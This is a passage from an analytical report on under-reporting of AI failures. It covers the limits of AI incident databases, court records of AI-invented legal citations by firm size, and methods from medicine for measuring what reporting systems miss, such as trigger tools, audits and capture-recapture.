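Official statistics supply only part of the missing premise. The US Census Bureau and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, ask businesses whether they use AI and publish the answers by firm size. Large firms are more likely to use it, but there are many more small firms, so small users could still outnumber large ones. For example, if half of 1,000 large firms and a tenth of 100,000 small firms used AI, there would be 500 large users and 10,000 small ones.

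This still would not show where most of the exposure is. A firm that occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot counts as one AI user, and so does a bank whose chatbot answers millions of customers. If each large firm in the example handled 1,000 times as many AI interactions as each small one, the small firms would account for 2% of use despite outnumbering the large firms twenty to one. Eurostat's survey also leaves out businesses with fewer than ten people, so it would not include the clinic.

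The available figures suggest that a few companies account for most use of consumer chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues cite estimates that OpenAI received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main generative AI platforms. OpenAI would therefore probably be prominent in the databases even if journalists treated every chatbot equally. There is no comparable figure for booking assistants, shop chatbots or accounting tools, which make up much of what small organisations use.

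The main reason to think the databases under-cover small deployments is therefore that failures in them are less likely to pass the filters between a failure and an entry. This holds whatever share of the entries involves large firms. It is a strong reason to expect lower coverage, but it doesn't show how much lower.

### What the data can be used for

The databases' operators do not claim that their records are complete. The OECD acknowledges that AIM probably contains only a subset of the world's incidents and calls it "a useful starting point" for evidence. In its overview of the project, it describes incidents in the media and academic publications as probably only a small subset. Mengesha and colleagues, who include the AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, treat the recorded harm as a lower bound on the true amount.

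A lower bound can be useful, since four well-documented cases of a dangerous failure are enough to show that it happens and may justify an investigation. The bound holds only if the count excludes duplicates and the allegations recorded in the databases are true. For low-grade failures, it is so far below any likely total that it is almost useless for estimating their scale.

A firm that plans to use a chatbot can also search the databases for how similar products went wrong and whom they harmed, though it may not learn the technical cause. Partly for this reason, the AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers. Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 reports tagged as responses were official, proactive statements, and even those lacked the technical detail that other developers would need.

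Researchers can build categories from such examples. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from AIM, and used them to refine existing lists of AI harms. In one incident, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a firearm, and armed police handcuffed a student. A single case like this justifies a category for false alarms with serious consequences, even if the collection is unrepresentative. The number of incidents in each category is a much less reliable guide to how often children suffer that kind of harm. Harms that never interest journalists may have no category.

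Some comparisons between recorded incidents also hold despite the bias. Allmendinger and colleagues compared each incident with the filings of the company involved and found that companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Missing incidents do not invalidate this contrast among the recorded ones, although the percentages might differ for companies that receive less coverage.

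Trends over time are more doubtful. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than relying on absolute numbers, because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 1% of incidents in both years, a doubling of entries means that incidents doubled. But if coverage halves between the two years, twice as many incidents would produce the same number of entries. Trout and colleagues suspect a decline of this sort, and McGregor is an author of both papers. A trend is therefore reliable only to the extent that reporters and contributors behaved in much the same way throughout.

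The data are unsuitable for ranking companies by safety or estimating how much AI harm comes from small organisations. An insurer could not use them to set a fair premium for the clinic, and a regulator who allocated inspections by share of entries would mostly inspect companies that journalists already watch. A search for failures of booking assistants might return no results because the products work well, or because thousands of receptionists have quietly corrected the assistants' mistakes.

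## Court records, where small firms' AI errors do appear

A lawyer's AI errors are harder to correct quietly than a receptionist's. If a brief (a written argument to a court) cites a case that an AI model invented, the opposing lawyer may look for the case, fail to find it and tell the judge. The judge may then describe the error in a public decision, where researchers can count it even if no journalist reports it. Most of the US law firms caught this way are very small.

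### Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting these decisions in April 2025 because he could find little data on "hallucinations", false material that an AI model presents as real. His collection, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. Most entries involve fake citations, but false quotations and misrepresented real cases also count. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions at his discretion.

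The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers said their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They used ChatGPT, which made up at least six decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

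The database had 87 cases on 18 May 2025, according to *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), a post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. A year later it had 1,455, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. The AI Incident Database also accepts filings that cite invented cases, but its entries for AI failures of every kind had reached only number 1697 that September, so it must have missed or combined many of the court cases. The OECD's AIM can also combine many errors into one entry. Its entry *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings* (2024) is based on an article that discussed the general problem and mentioned several real cases.

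Some of the growth in Charlotin's total reflects his search effort. He relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court information is easier to obtain. The most recent figures are also incomplete. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, a decline that Charlotin attributes largely to better AI models and tools. By these figures, if decisions were spread evenly over the second quarter, about 1,630 relevant decisions existed by 17 May, but the database then had only 1,455. Charlotin apparently found the other 175 or so later, so the third-quarter count may still rise.

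### The size of the firms

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University examined which lawyers make these errors. She downloaded the US cases on 9 October 2025 and kept those in which a lawyer or paralegal was responsible. After she removed a duplicate and two misclassified cases, 114 remained, dated between June 2023 and October 2025. She identified the firms from the court orders or, where an order did not name them, from other court records. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the total was 129 firms, counting two government offices.

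The database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn looked it up by hand on firms' websites and in sources such as legal directories. She sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example from the lack of a website and a practice name like "Law Office of Jane Smith".

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
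| 101–700 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

About 90% of the firms therefore had 25 lawyers or fewer. Guessing wrong about whether a lawyer worked alone or with two colleagues would not change this figure. Five small-firm lawyers appeared in 12 cases between them, but counting each of them once would lower the share by less than a percentage point.

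The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and family cases, which do not divide neatly into two sides. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, and 18 of these involved ChatGPT.

People who represented themselves accounted for 160 US cases in the same download, more than lawyers did. They were still the majority in June 2026, at about 60% of 1,058 US cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its entries to parties without a lawyer, including companies that argued their own case, and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. A small business can therefore enter this record without hiring a lawyer. The physiotherapy clinic might, for example, if a former employee sued it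 and the owner wrote the defence with a chatbot. Employment tribunals account for 24% of Lee's entries, more than any other type of court.

### Whether small firms err more often

Pfefferkorn calls a small or solo practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff the "archetype" of this kind of error. This is a fair description of the typical recorded case, but it does not show that small firms err more often, because they may also file most of the briefs. If small firms file a share *s* of all briefs, the calculation is

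ratio = (0.9 / 0.1) ÷ (s / (1 − s))

The ratio shows how many times as likely a small firm's brief is to lead to an entry as a large firm's. If small firms file 70% of briefs, the ratio is about 3.9. If they file 90%, it is 1, meaning firm size makes no difference.

There seems to be no count of briefs by firm size. The best substitute is the Federal Judicial Center's *FJC Civil Rules Survey, Preliminary Report to the Committee*, which covered lawyers from US federal civil cases that ended in late 2008 and had a 47% response rate. About 60% of respondents worked at firms of up to 25 lawyers. The share was 92.2% among those who mainly represented plaintiffs, 35.5% among those who mainly represented defendants and 62.4% among those who did both about equally. A newer survey of 503 litigators, the Duke Bolch Judicial Institute's *Survey of Members of Seven National Bar Organizations* (2019),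 puts the overall share at 54.7%, but members of national bar organisations may not be typical.

| Small firms' share (*s*) | Source of the estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | Duke Bolch Judicial Institute | 7.5 |
| 60% | Federal Judicial Center, all respondents | 6 |
| 72% | Federal Judicial Center, adjusted for plaintiffs and defendants | 3.5 |
| 90% | The share at which the difference disappears | 1 |

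The 72% in the table adjusts for the large number of plaintiffs' lawyers in Pfefferkorn's cases. If firm size made no difference on either side, about 72% of a group of 64 plaintiffs' lawyers and 35 defendants' lawyers would still come from small firms. Some of the apparent effect of firm size may therefore come from the kind of work small firms do.

All these estimates of *s* are weak. They count lawyers instead of briefs, and the federal survey is almost two decades old and leaves out state courts. Small firms probably handle a larger share of the family and probate work in those courts, which would raise *s* and lower the ratio. They would have to file 90% of all briefs for the difference to disappear, so their briefs probably lead to entries more often.

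This could be because small firms use AI more. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Comparing error rates would require such a figure for each size of firm.

Large firms may also catch more errors before filing. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Partner at a Big Firm … Received Memos with Fake Case Cites*, a law professor relays a partner's account of memos with fake citations from two junior colleagues. The AI tool had failed there too, but the fake citations reached a partner before they could reach a court. A lawyer who works alone has no partner to read the draft. The account is second-hand and doesn't show how often partners intercept such errors, but if this is common, small firms file more errors even when their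 AI tools are no worse.

Large firms may also settle their errors quietly. A firm that discovers a fake citation after filing could apologise to the other side, pay for the wasted time and submit a corrected brief before the judge writes anything. Court decisions would then omit a larger share of large firms' errors, which would account for part of the difference. If a large firm's filed error were half as likely as a small firm's to appear in a decision, a ratio of 6 would fall to 3. The difference would disappear only if the large firm's error were one-sixth as likely to appear. Nobody seems to have counted these settlements.

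Internal review and money don't fully protect firms from AI errors. Pfefferkorn's cases include K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) mentions hallucinations in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

### Why courts expose these errors

Small firms' mistakes appear in court records because litigation gives other people a reason to look for them and a place to write them down. The opposing lawyer is paid to win, and an invented precedent is an obvious weakness in the other side's argument, but this incentive has limits. Reason's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* notes that many citations support uncontroversial points and that checking all of them costs the client money.

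If the opponent misses the error, the judge may still find it. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which a federal appeals court found that about half the cases in a brief did not exist or came from a different court. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. They imposed a $5,000 fine on the lawyer who had signed the brief. But judges have little time for this work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* quotes a judge in Laredo, Texas, who wrote that there were "scant resources to spare" for finding such errors.

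A judge has to decide the dispute and often gives written reasons, which become public. The brief, signed by its author, also survives, unlike the clinic's wrong bookings. Charlotin does not require an injury or a sympathetic victim, so his database can include an error that only wasted some of the court's time.

A fake citation is also easy to prove. The non-profit Free Law Project has a free tool that checks whether a cited case exists (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). An invented case also suggests that AI was the cause, because such inventions were rare before language models, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026).

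Other AI errors are much harder to recognise. Someone has to read a real case carefully to discover that it does not support the argument it is cited for. If an AI model needlessly concedes a point, the result can look like ordinary legal writing, and Hicks notes that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case would catch it. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and asked AI systems to find them. The best system reliably detected cases that did not exist but found only 52.8% of incorrect page references. Court records therefore probably over-represent the errors that are easiest to prove.

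Checking citations also depends on access to the law. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* contrasts the United States, where many decisions are behind paywalls, with Canada, where a free national database contains most decisions. A Canadian without a lawyer can check for free whether a case exists.

### Other settings

The table compares court filings with other places where a small organisation's AI errors might become known. The entries are approximate because practice differs between countries.

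| Setting | Who has a reason to check? | Who must decide? | Is there a public record? | Can an outsider prove the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing | The opponent | A judge | Usually | Easily, for a fake citation |
| Planning application | Neighbours and officials | The planning authority | Often | Often, from maps and measurements |
| Tax return | The tax authority | The tax authority | Only after an appeal | Not without the accounts |
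| Insurance claim | The insurer | The insurer | Only after a formal dispute | Not without the claim file |
| Shop's chatbot | Hardly anyone | Nobody | No | Rarely, without the conversation |
| Private tutor's marking | Hardly anyone | Nobody | No | Rarely, without the pupil's work |

Planning applications are the records most similar to court filings. If a small architecture firm's AI tool invents a planning rule, an objector can check whether the rule exists and write to the planning authority, which often publishes both the application and the objections.

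Tax authorities and insurers have a strong financial reason to find errors, but they usually deal with them in private. An AI error in a tax return may lead to a corrected bill and a penalty, and it becomes public if the taxpayer appeals. Lee's collection includes one entry from Scotland's tax tribunal and seven from disputes at the UK Intellectual Property Office, which registers trade marks and patents.

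No comparable institution examines errors by the chatbot or the tutor. A customer who receives a wrong price may never learn the right one, and a pupil is unlikely to ask a second teacher to mark the same essay. Errors by the clinic's booking assistant are only slightly more likely to come to light. The receptionist can check a wrong time against the diary, but nobody has to rule on the error or publish the result, so it can remain private.

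### What the court record misses

Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". His database can support this only for errors that courts have written about. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) lists three ways other errors are missed: nobody notices them, the court notices them but does not mention them, or the decision never reaches a searchable collection.

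The number of errors that nobody notices could be large. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks. GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its citations or attached the wrong case name to them. If such errors occur independently, an unchecked brief with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of surveyed lawyers use AI for legal research, and infers that hallucinations are probably far more common than the reported cases suggest. How much more common depends on how many of these lawyers check the results, which the 70% figure doesn't measure.

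Courts do not always catch their own AI errors either. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker in which 16 of 1,345 incidents involved judges. According to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court*, federal courts withdrew two decisions because a law clerk had apparently misused AI.

A judge may never mention an error, even after someone notices it. The lawyer may file a corrected brief, the parties may settle, or the judge may ignore the doubtful citation and decide the case on other grounds.

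Unpublished decisions make small firms' errors especially hard to study. State courts hear the vast majority of US cases, but their trial rulings seldom reach the main legal research services. In an early search, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) found 11 cases of AI hallucinations, eight from federal trial courts and only one from a state trial court. By June 2026, Charlotin's database had about 720 federal cases and 340 state cases, according to UNC Law Library. Solo lawyers and people without a lawyer probably handle many of their cases in state trial courts, so court records may leave out many of their errors even where small firms are prominent.

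## How medicine measures what its reporting systems miss

Charlotin's database shows how many fake citations judges wrote about, but not how many went unnoticed. Hospitals and drug regulators have the same problem. A low number of reports could mean that little went wrong or that few people reported what went wrong.

The under-reporting rate is the share of real events that nobody reported, or one minus coverage. To measure it, researchers need a second count of the same kind of event that does not rely on the reports. They then check how many events in the second count also have a report:

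under-reporting rate = 1 − (events in both counts ÷ events in the second count)

Suppose an auditor checks the physiotherapy clinic's records and finds 50 appointments that the AI assistant booked for the wrong time. If the clinic reported three of them to the assistant's developer, the under-reporting rate is 94%.

The second count has to be independent of the first. If the auditor only asked the receptionist which errors she remembered, both her list and her earlier reports would omit the errors she never noticed. She might list ten errors, including the three she reported, and the share of errors that went unreported would appear to be only 70%.

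### Drug reactions

Drug regulators run systems that let doctors and others report suspected adverse drug reactions, the harmful effects of medicines. This is called passive surveillance because the regulator waits for reports. To measure what these systems miss, researchers study a defined group of patients intensively and check which of the reactions they find also reached the reporting system.

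*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

This range is wide. Each report represents between five and six reactions if 82% go unreported, about 17 if 94% do, and 50 if 98% do. A regulator with 100 reports could therefore be dealing with about 560 reactions or 5,000. The median is not a safe correction factor for another drug, and it is even less safe for AI failures.

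Under-reporting was lower for serious reactions in some settings. In five of the general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions but 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, however, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

Reporting rates vary even more across individual studies of severe reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years were reported to the national monitoring programme. In Australia, one centre had reported 71.6% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions, and a study of 80 patients with anaphylaxis (a sudden, dangerous allergic reaction)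 found reports for 47.5%. All these reactions are hard to overlook, so severity alone does not determine whether doctors report an event.

The second count can also be incomplete. In one method used in England, researchers identify everyone who has received a new drug and ask the prescribing doctors what happened to each patient. They also ask which events the doctors suspected the drug had caused and which they reported. If a doctor mistook a reaction for a new illness, that reaction is missing from both the suspected reactions and the reports, so the true under-reporting rate is higher than the measured one.

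Researchers can also compare rates without matching individual events. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) did this for a glaucoma medicine and for artificial tears. It compared the number of reactions people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number an active surveillance study found per 10,000 daily doses used. Active surveillance means seeking out events in a defined group.

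This approach works even when the reports are anonymous, but it needs accurate exposure figures. If patients throw away half of what they buy, the reporting rate per dose used is twice the rate per dose sold, so a comparison based on sales exaggerates the under-reporting.

### Reviewing hospital records

Researchers can search hospitals' detailed patient notes for adverse events, meaning harm associated with medical care. Reading every page takes too long for routine use, so the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, developed a faster method called the Global Trigger Tool.

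Two or three reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, search the records of discharged patients for "triggers", entries that often accompany harm, such as an order to stop a medicine, an abnormal laboratory result or the use of an antidote. A trigger can appear when nothing went wrong (an abnormal result may come from the patient's illness), so the reviewers investigate each one to establish whether an adverse event occurred and how severe it was. A physician then checks their conclusions.

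Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared this tool with two common methods: automatic screening of discharge codes, the standard codes for a patient's diagnoses and treatment, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system. They used the records of 795 randomly selected adults admitted to three large US hospitals in October 2004. To test each method, they also carried out a fuller review of everything on file about the patients at one hospital.

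| Method | Adverse events | Share of the 393 events | Share of harmed patients detected at the hospital with the fuller review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 90.1% | 94.9% |
| Discharge codes | 35 | 8.9% | 5.8% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1.0% | 0% |

Voluntary reports therefore covered about 1% of the known events, although all three hospitals had well-established safety programmes and had encouraged staff to report.

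The three numbers add up to 393, so no event was counted under more than one method. Either no two methods found the same event, or Classen and colleagues credited each event to only one method, in which case staff may have reported more than four. Crediting each event once would not explain why voluntary reports identified none of the harmed patients at the hospital with the fuller review.

The trigger tool also missed some events. It detected only four of the eight events in the most severe category, death, and the other four came from discharge codes. Classen and colleagues consider their total a minimum because staff do not record every adverse event and studies that observe care directly find more.

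The total also depends on the definition of harm. Classen and colleagues found adverse events in 33.2% of admissions, compared with 3.9% in an earlier study in New York. They attribute part of the difference to their broader definition, which included injuries that needed only extra monitoring or treatment. If staff mainly report serious harm, including minor harm also tends to raise the measured under-reporting rate. This would matter for AI errors, because most low-grade failures are too minor for anyone to think of reporting.

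All the authors had ties to the institute that developed the tool, and the institute paid for part of the study. But government auditors who used a modified version of the tool also found that hospitals' reporting systems missed most harm.

### The Inspector General's studies

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured 14% of the harm events among patients on Medicare. Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

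HHS OIG began with a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders selected the cases that suggested harm, and physicians reviewed the records of 420 cases and identified 302 events. HHS OIG described each event to the hospital and asked whether its reporting systems contained the event. The hospitals replied about 293 events. Their reporting systems had captured 40 of them, including only 2 of the 18 most serious events, which caused permanent disability or death.

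HHS OIG traced each event individually, so the overlap between the two counts is clear, unlike in the study by Classen and colleagues. But the method depends on the hospitals' answers. HHS OIG noted that poor record-keeping, the delay of about two years or fear of liability might have led some hospitals to leave out reports they had, so the true share could be somewhat higher than 14%.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018, using events from its *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), a record review in which 25% of patients had suffered harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) found that hospitals missed about half of these events. They captured 94 of 266, or 35%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, HHS OIG could not determine whether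 hospitals had captured the other 16%.

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events with a reply | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Undetermined | None | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting systems, including specialised ones | Incident reporting or other surveillance systems |
| Time before HHS OIG asked | About two years | About five years |

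HHS OIG writes in a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), that the change since 2012 "suggests improvement". Hospitals probably know about more of the harm than they used to, but the figures do not show that staff report more of it. In the 2012 study, nurses submitted 31 of the 40 reports. In the 2025 study, hospitals most often learned of the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), as Fierce Healthcare reported.

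Relying more on record review also makes the two counts less independent. If a hospital searches the same notes as the auditors, both will tend to find the well-documented events and miss the ones nobody wrote down, which makes the hospital's coverage look better than it is.

Outside bodies received reports of 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, but HHS OIG found that they had reported only five of those. They reported another seven voluntarily. A public AI incident database is in a similar position to these outside bodies, except that hardly anyone is required to report to it.

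Another organisation's records can sometimes provide the second count. A September 2025 report listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that seriously injured their residents and put them in hospital. A hospital stay leaves a record that the nursing home does not control, but few errors by a small firm's AI system leave a record outside the firm.

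### Capture-recapture

The studies so far treat the second count as nearly complete. Capture-recapture instead uses two incomplete lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A contains 200 events, list B contains 150, and 60 events are on both. Together the lists show 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different events. Of the 150 events on list B, 60 (40%) are also on list A. If list B is a fair sample of all events, then list A must contain about 40% of all events. Since list A has 200, the total is about 500:

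total = (events on A × events on B) ÷ events on both = 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500

About 210 events are therefore missing from both lists. The under-reporting rate is 60% for list A, 70% for list B and 42% for the two combined. This way of estimating the total number of events is called the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a total of 497, with a 95% interval of about 417 to 576.

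The interval allows only for chance. The estimate also depends on four assumptions:

- Both lists draw on the same fixed set of events, with the same period, place and definition.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two records describe the same event. If they overlooked ten of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise from 500 to 600.
- An event's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. If the editors of list B copied from list A, so that the lists shared 100 events, the estimate would fall to 300.
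- On at least one list, every event has the same chance of inclusion.

Researchers can seldom check these assumptions, because they don't know the true total. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method where the total was known. AI agents carried out tasks on a computer system while a hidden ledger counted every action. Theodoro then tried to estimate the total from three incomplete records: two activity logs and the final state of the system, which showed what the agents had changed.

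In the main test, Theodoro shut down the relays that carried both activity logs at the same moment and later restarted them. The 95% interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs when the final state was included, but in only 10 when the two activity logs were used alone. The logs often lost the same actions, so they overlapped far more than independent lists would. The final state helped because it was a different kind of evidence that did not pass through the relays.

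The method can fail without any warning in the result. In another test, Theodoro simulated a rate of record loss that was a fifth higher for actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true total only 18.7% of the time, yet it was hardly wider than before. Matching errors also made the interval much less reliable. In one environment, records had no shared identification number, and Theodoro matched them by what the action did. The interval contained the true total 40.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% when the matching was exact, because different actions with the same effect looked like one action. The same booking error at two clinics could likewise be mistaken for a single incident.

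### Two databases that read the same news

Capture-recapture looks well suited to AI incidents, since several databases already exist and their entries partly overlap. But nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for them. Theodoro lists other uses of the method in AI, such as estimating how complete a security audit is and how many labelling errors a dataset contains. In the work on labelling errors, the intervals around the estimates were too wide for the method to improve on a simple count.

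The main obstacle is that the databases aren't independent. Richards and colleagues note that the AIAAIC Repository, like the AIID and AIM, takes its incidents mainly from the news and trade press. Agarwal and Nene also counted AIAAIC among the AIID's main submitters, so some events are on both lists because AIAAIC submitted them to the AIID.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 AI incidents in a year and the press covers 1,000 of them, 200 in prominent stories and 800 in minor ones. Each of the two databases records 80% of the prominent stories and 10% of the minor ones. Within each group, whether one database records a story is independent of whether the other does.

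| Kind of incident | Real number | In database A | In database B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent news story | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 |
| Minor news story | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| No news coverage | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **240** | **240** | **136** |

The estimate is 240 × 240 ÷ 136, or about 424 incidents, but the true number is more than 20 times as high. A researcher who saw only the two lists would conclude that each database covered 57% of all incidents, when in fact each covered 2.4%.

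Two errors produce this result. First, prominent stories tend to enter both databases, which makes the overlap too large. If every news story had the same chance of inclusion, two lists of 240 entries would share only about 58, and the estimate would be about 1,000.

Even this better estimate would omit the 9,000 incidents without news coverage. They cannot enter either database, so they affect neither the length of the lists nor the overlap. The estimate would still be about 1,000 whether there were 90,000 of them or none. Two news-sourced databases can therefore show, at best, how many incidents the press covered. The estimate would almost certainly leave out the clinic's wrong bookings.

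A third list helps only if it draws on different material. With three lists, statisticians can allow for dependence between any two, but they still have to make an assumption about all three together that they cannot test with the data. A third news-sourced database would also contain none of the 9,000 incidents. Court decisions are a partly different source, but comparing Charlotin's collection with another search of court decisions would only estimate how many decisions mention fake citations, and would miss the fake citations that no judge mentioned.

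If a researcher failed to match AIM's duplicate entries to the AIID's record of the same event, the estimate would instead rise. Entries also differ in how many cases they cover. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbots' harmful responses about self-harm in 2025, they found 12 matching entries. Six concerned individual people, three described safety tests and three were composite accounts, two of which represented thousands of cases. Together, the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm, so it would make little sense to treat each entry as one event.

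Their estimate of about 4 million conversations with such responses in 2025 is the closest thing to a second count for AI. But dividing the six individual cases by the 4 million would not give the coverage, because most of the cases involved people who were harmed, while the estimate includes responses that harmed nobody. For harms that are too diffuse or private for individual reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

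### A second count for small AI deployments

The HHS OIG studies are a better model for small deployments than capture-recapture, because the auditors could find events that nobody had reported. A similar study would start with a random sample of small organisations that use one kind of AI system, such as booking assistants. Volunteers would be easier to recruit, but organisations that volunteer for an audit may be more careful than most.

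The researchers would then need records that contain signs of a failure even if nobody reported it. Hospitals already keep such records for every patient. A small clinic may not, because each corrected booking replaces the wrong one. The researchers would probably have to arrange in advance for the system to save its conversations and for the diary to keep the original bookings. Reviewers could search these for triggers, such as an appointment time that staff changed soon after the patient arrived.

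The researchers would also need a fixed definition of a failure. If one wrong setting causes 50 wrong bookings, they could count one failure or 50. They would have to apply the same rule to the reports, because a single support ticket might cover all 50. They would also have to decide whether to count an error that the receptionist corrected before it affected a patient. The AIID would usually exclude such an error, but a study of low-grade failures might include it because she spent time correcting it.

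The sample would have to be large. If each clinic took 300 bookings a month and one booking in 500 had an error, researchers would need a month of records from 500 clinics to find about 300 errors. The sample should also cover several products, since errors from one product may share a cause.

For each error, the researchers would check whether the clinic kept a note of it, whether the clinic told the developer and whether a public database had an entry. They would probably find no database entries. If none of 300 independent errors had one, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the database covers less than about 1% of them. To show that coverage was below one in 5,600, the invented figure for small deployments in the earlier worked example, they would need about 16,800 errors with no entries.

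The first two checks would be more informative. If clinics had recorded 90 of the 300 errors and told the developer about nine, researchers would have measured the recording and disclosure rates, which so far are guesses. If researchers also counted all the bookings, they could calculate how often the assistants fail and compare that with the developer's support tickets per booking, without matching individual errors.

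## Who reports least in medicine, and why

A second count can show how many events went unreported, but not why. Drug-safety researchers have studied the reasons since the 1970s, mostly by asking doctors, nurses and pharmacists. A doctor who suspects a drug reaction is in a similar position to the receptionist who finds a wrong booking. Each has dealt with the immediate problem and must decide whether to spend more time reporting it to a distant organisation.

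### The reasons clinicians give

In 1976 William Inman, a British drug safety specialist, proposed a list of attitudes that keep doctors from reporting suspected adverse reactions. The list became known as the "seven deadly sins", although researchers have since extended it well beyond seven. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used an extended version to sort the reasons for underreporting in 65 studies from 36 countries.

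| Reason | Share of studies that reported it | Typical share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what, how or where to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lack of time or interest, postponing, forgetting | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Belief that drugs on the market are safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Belief that nobody can be sure of the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
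| No reporting form available | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| Belief that reporting is not their duty | 18.5% | 20.9% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

The share of studies that mention a given reason for not reporting depends partly on what researchers thought to ask. Only six studies mentioned a lack of feedback, but respondents in those six named it more often than respondents in other studies named lawsuits.

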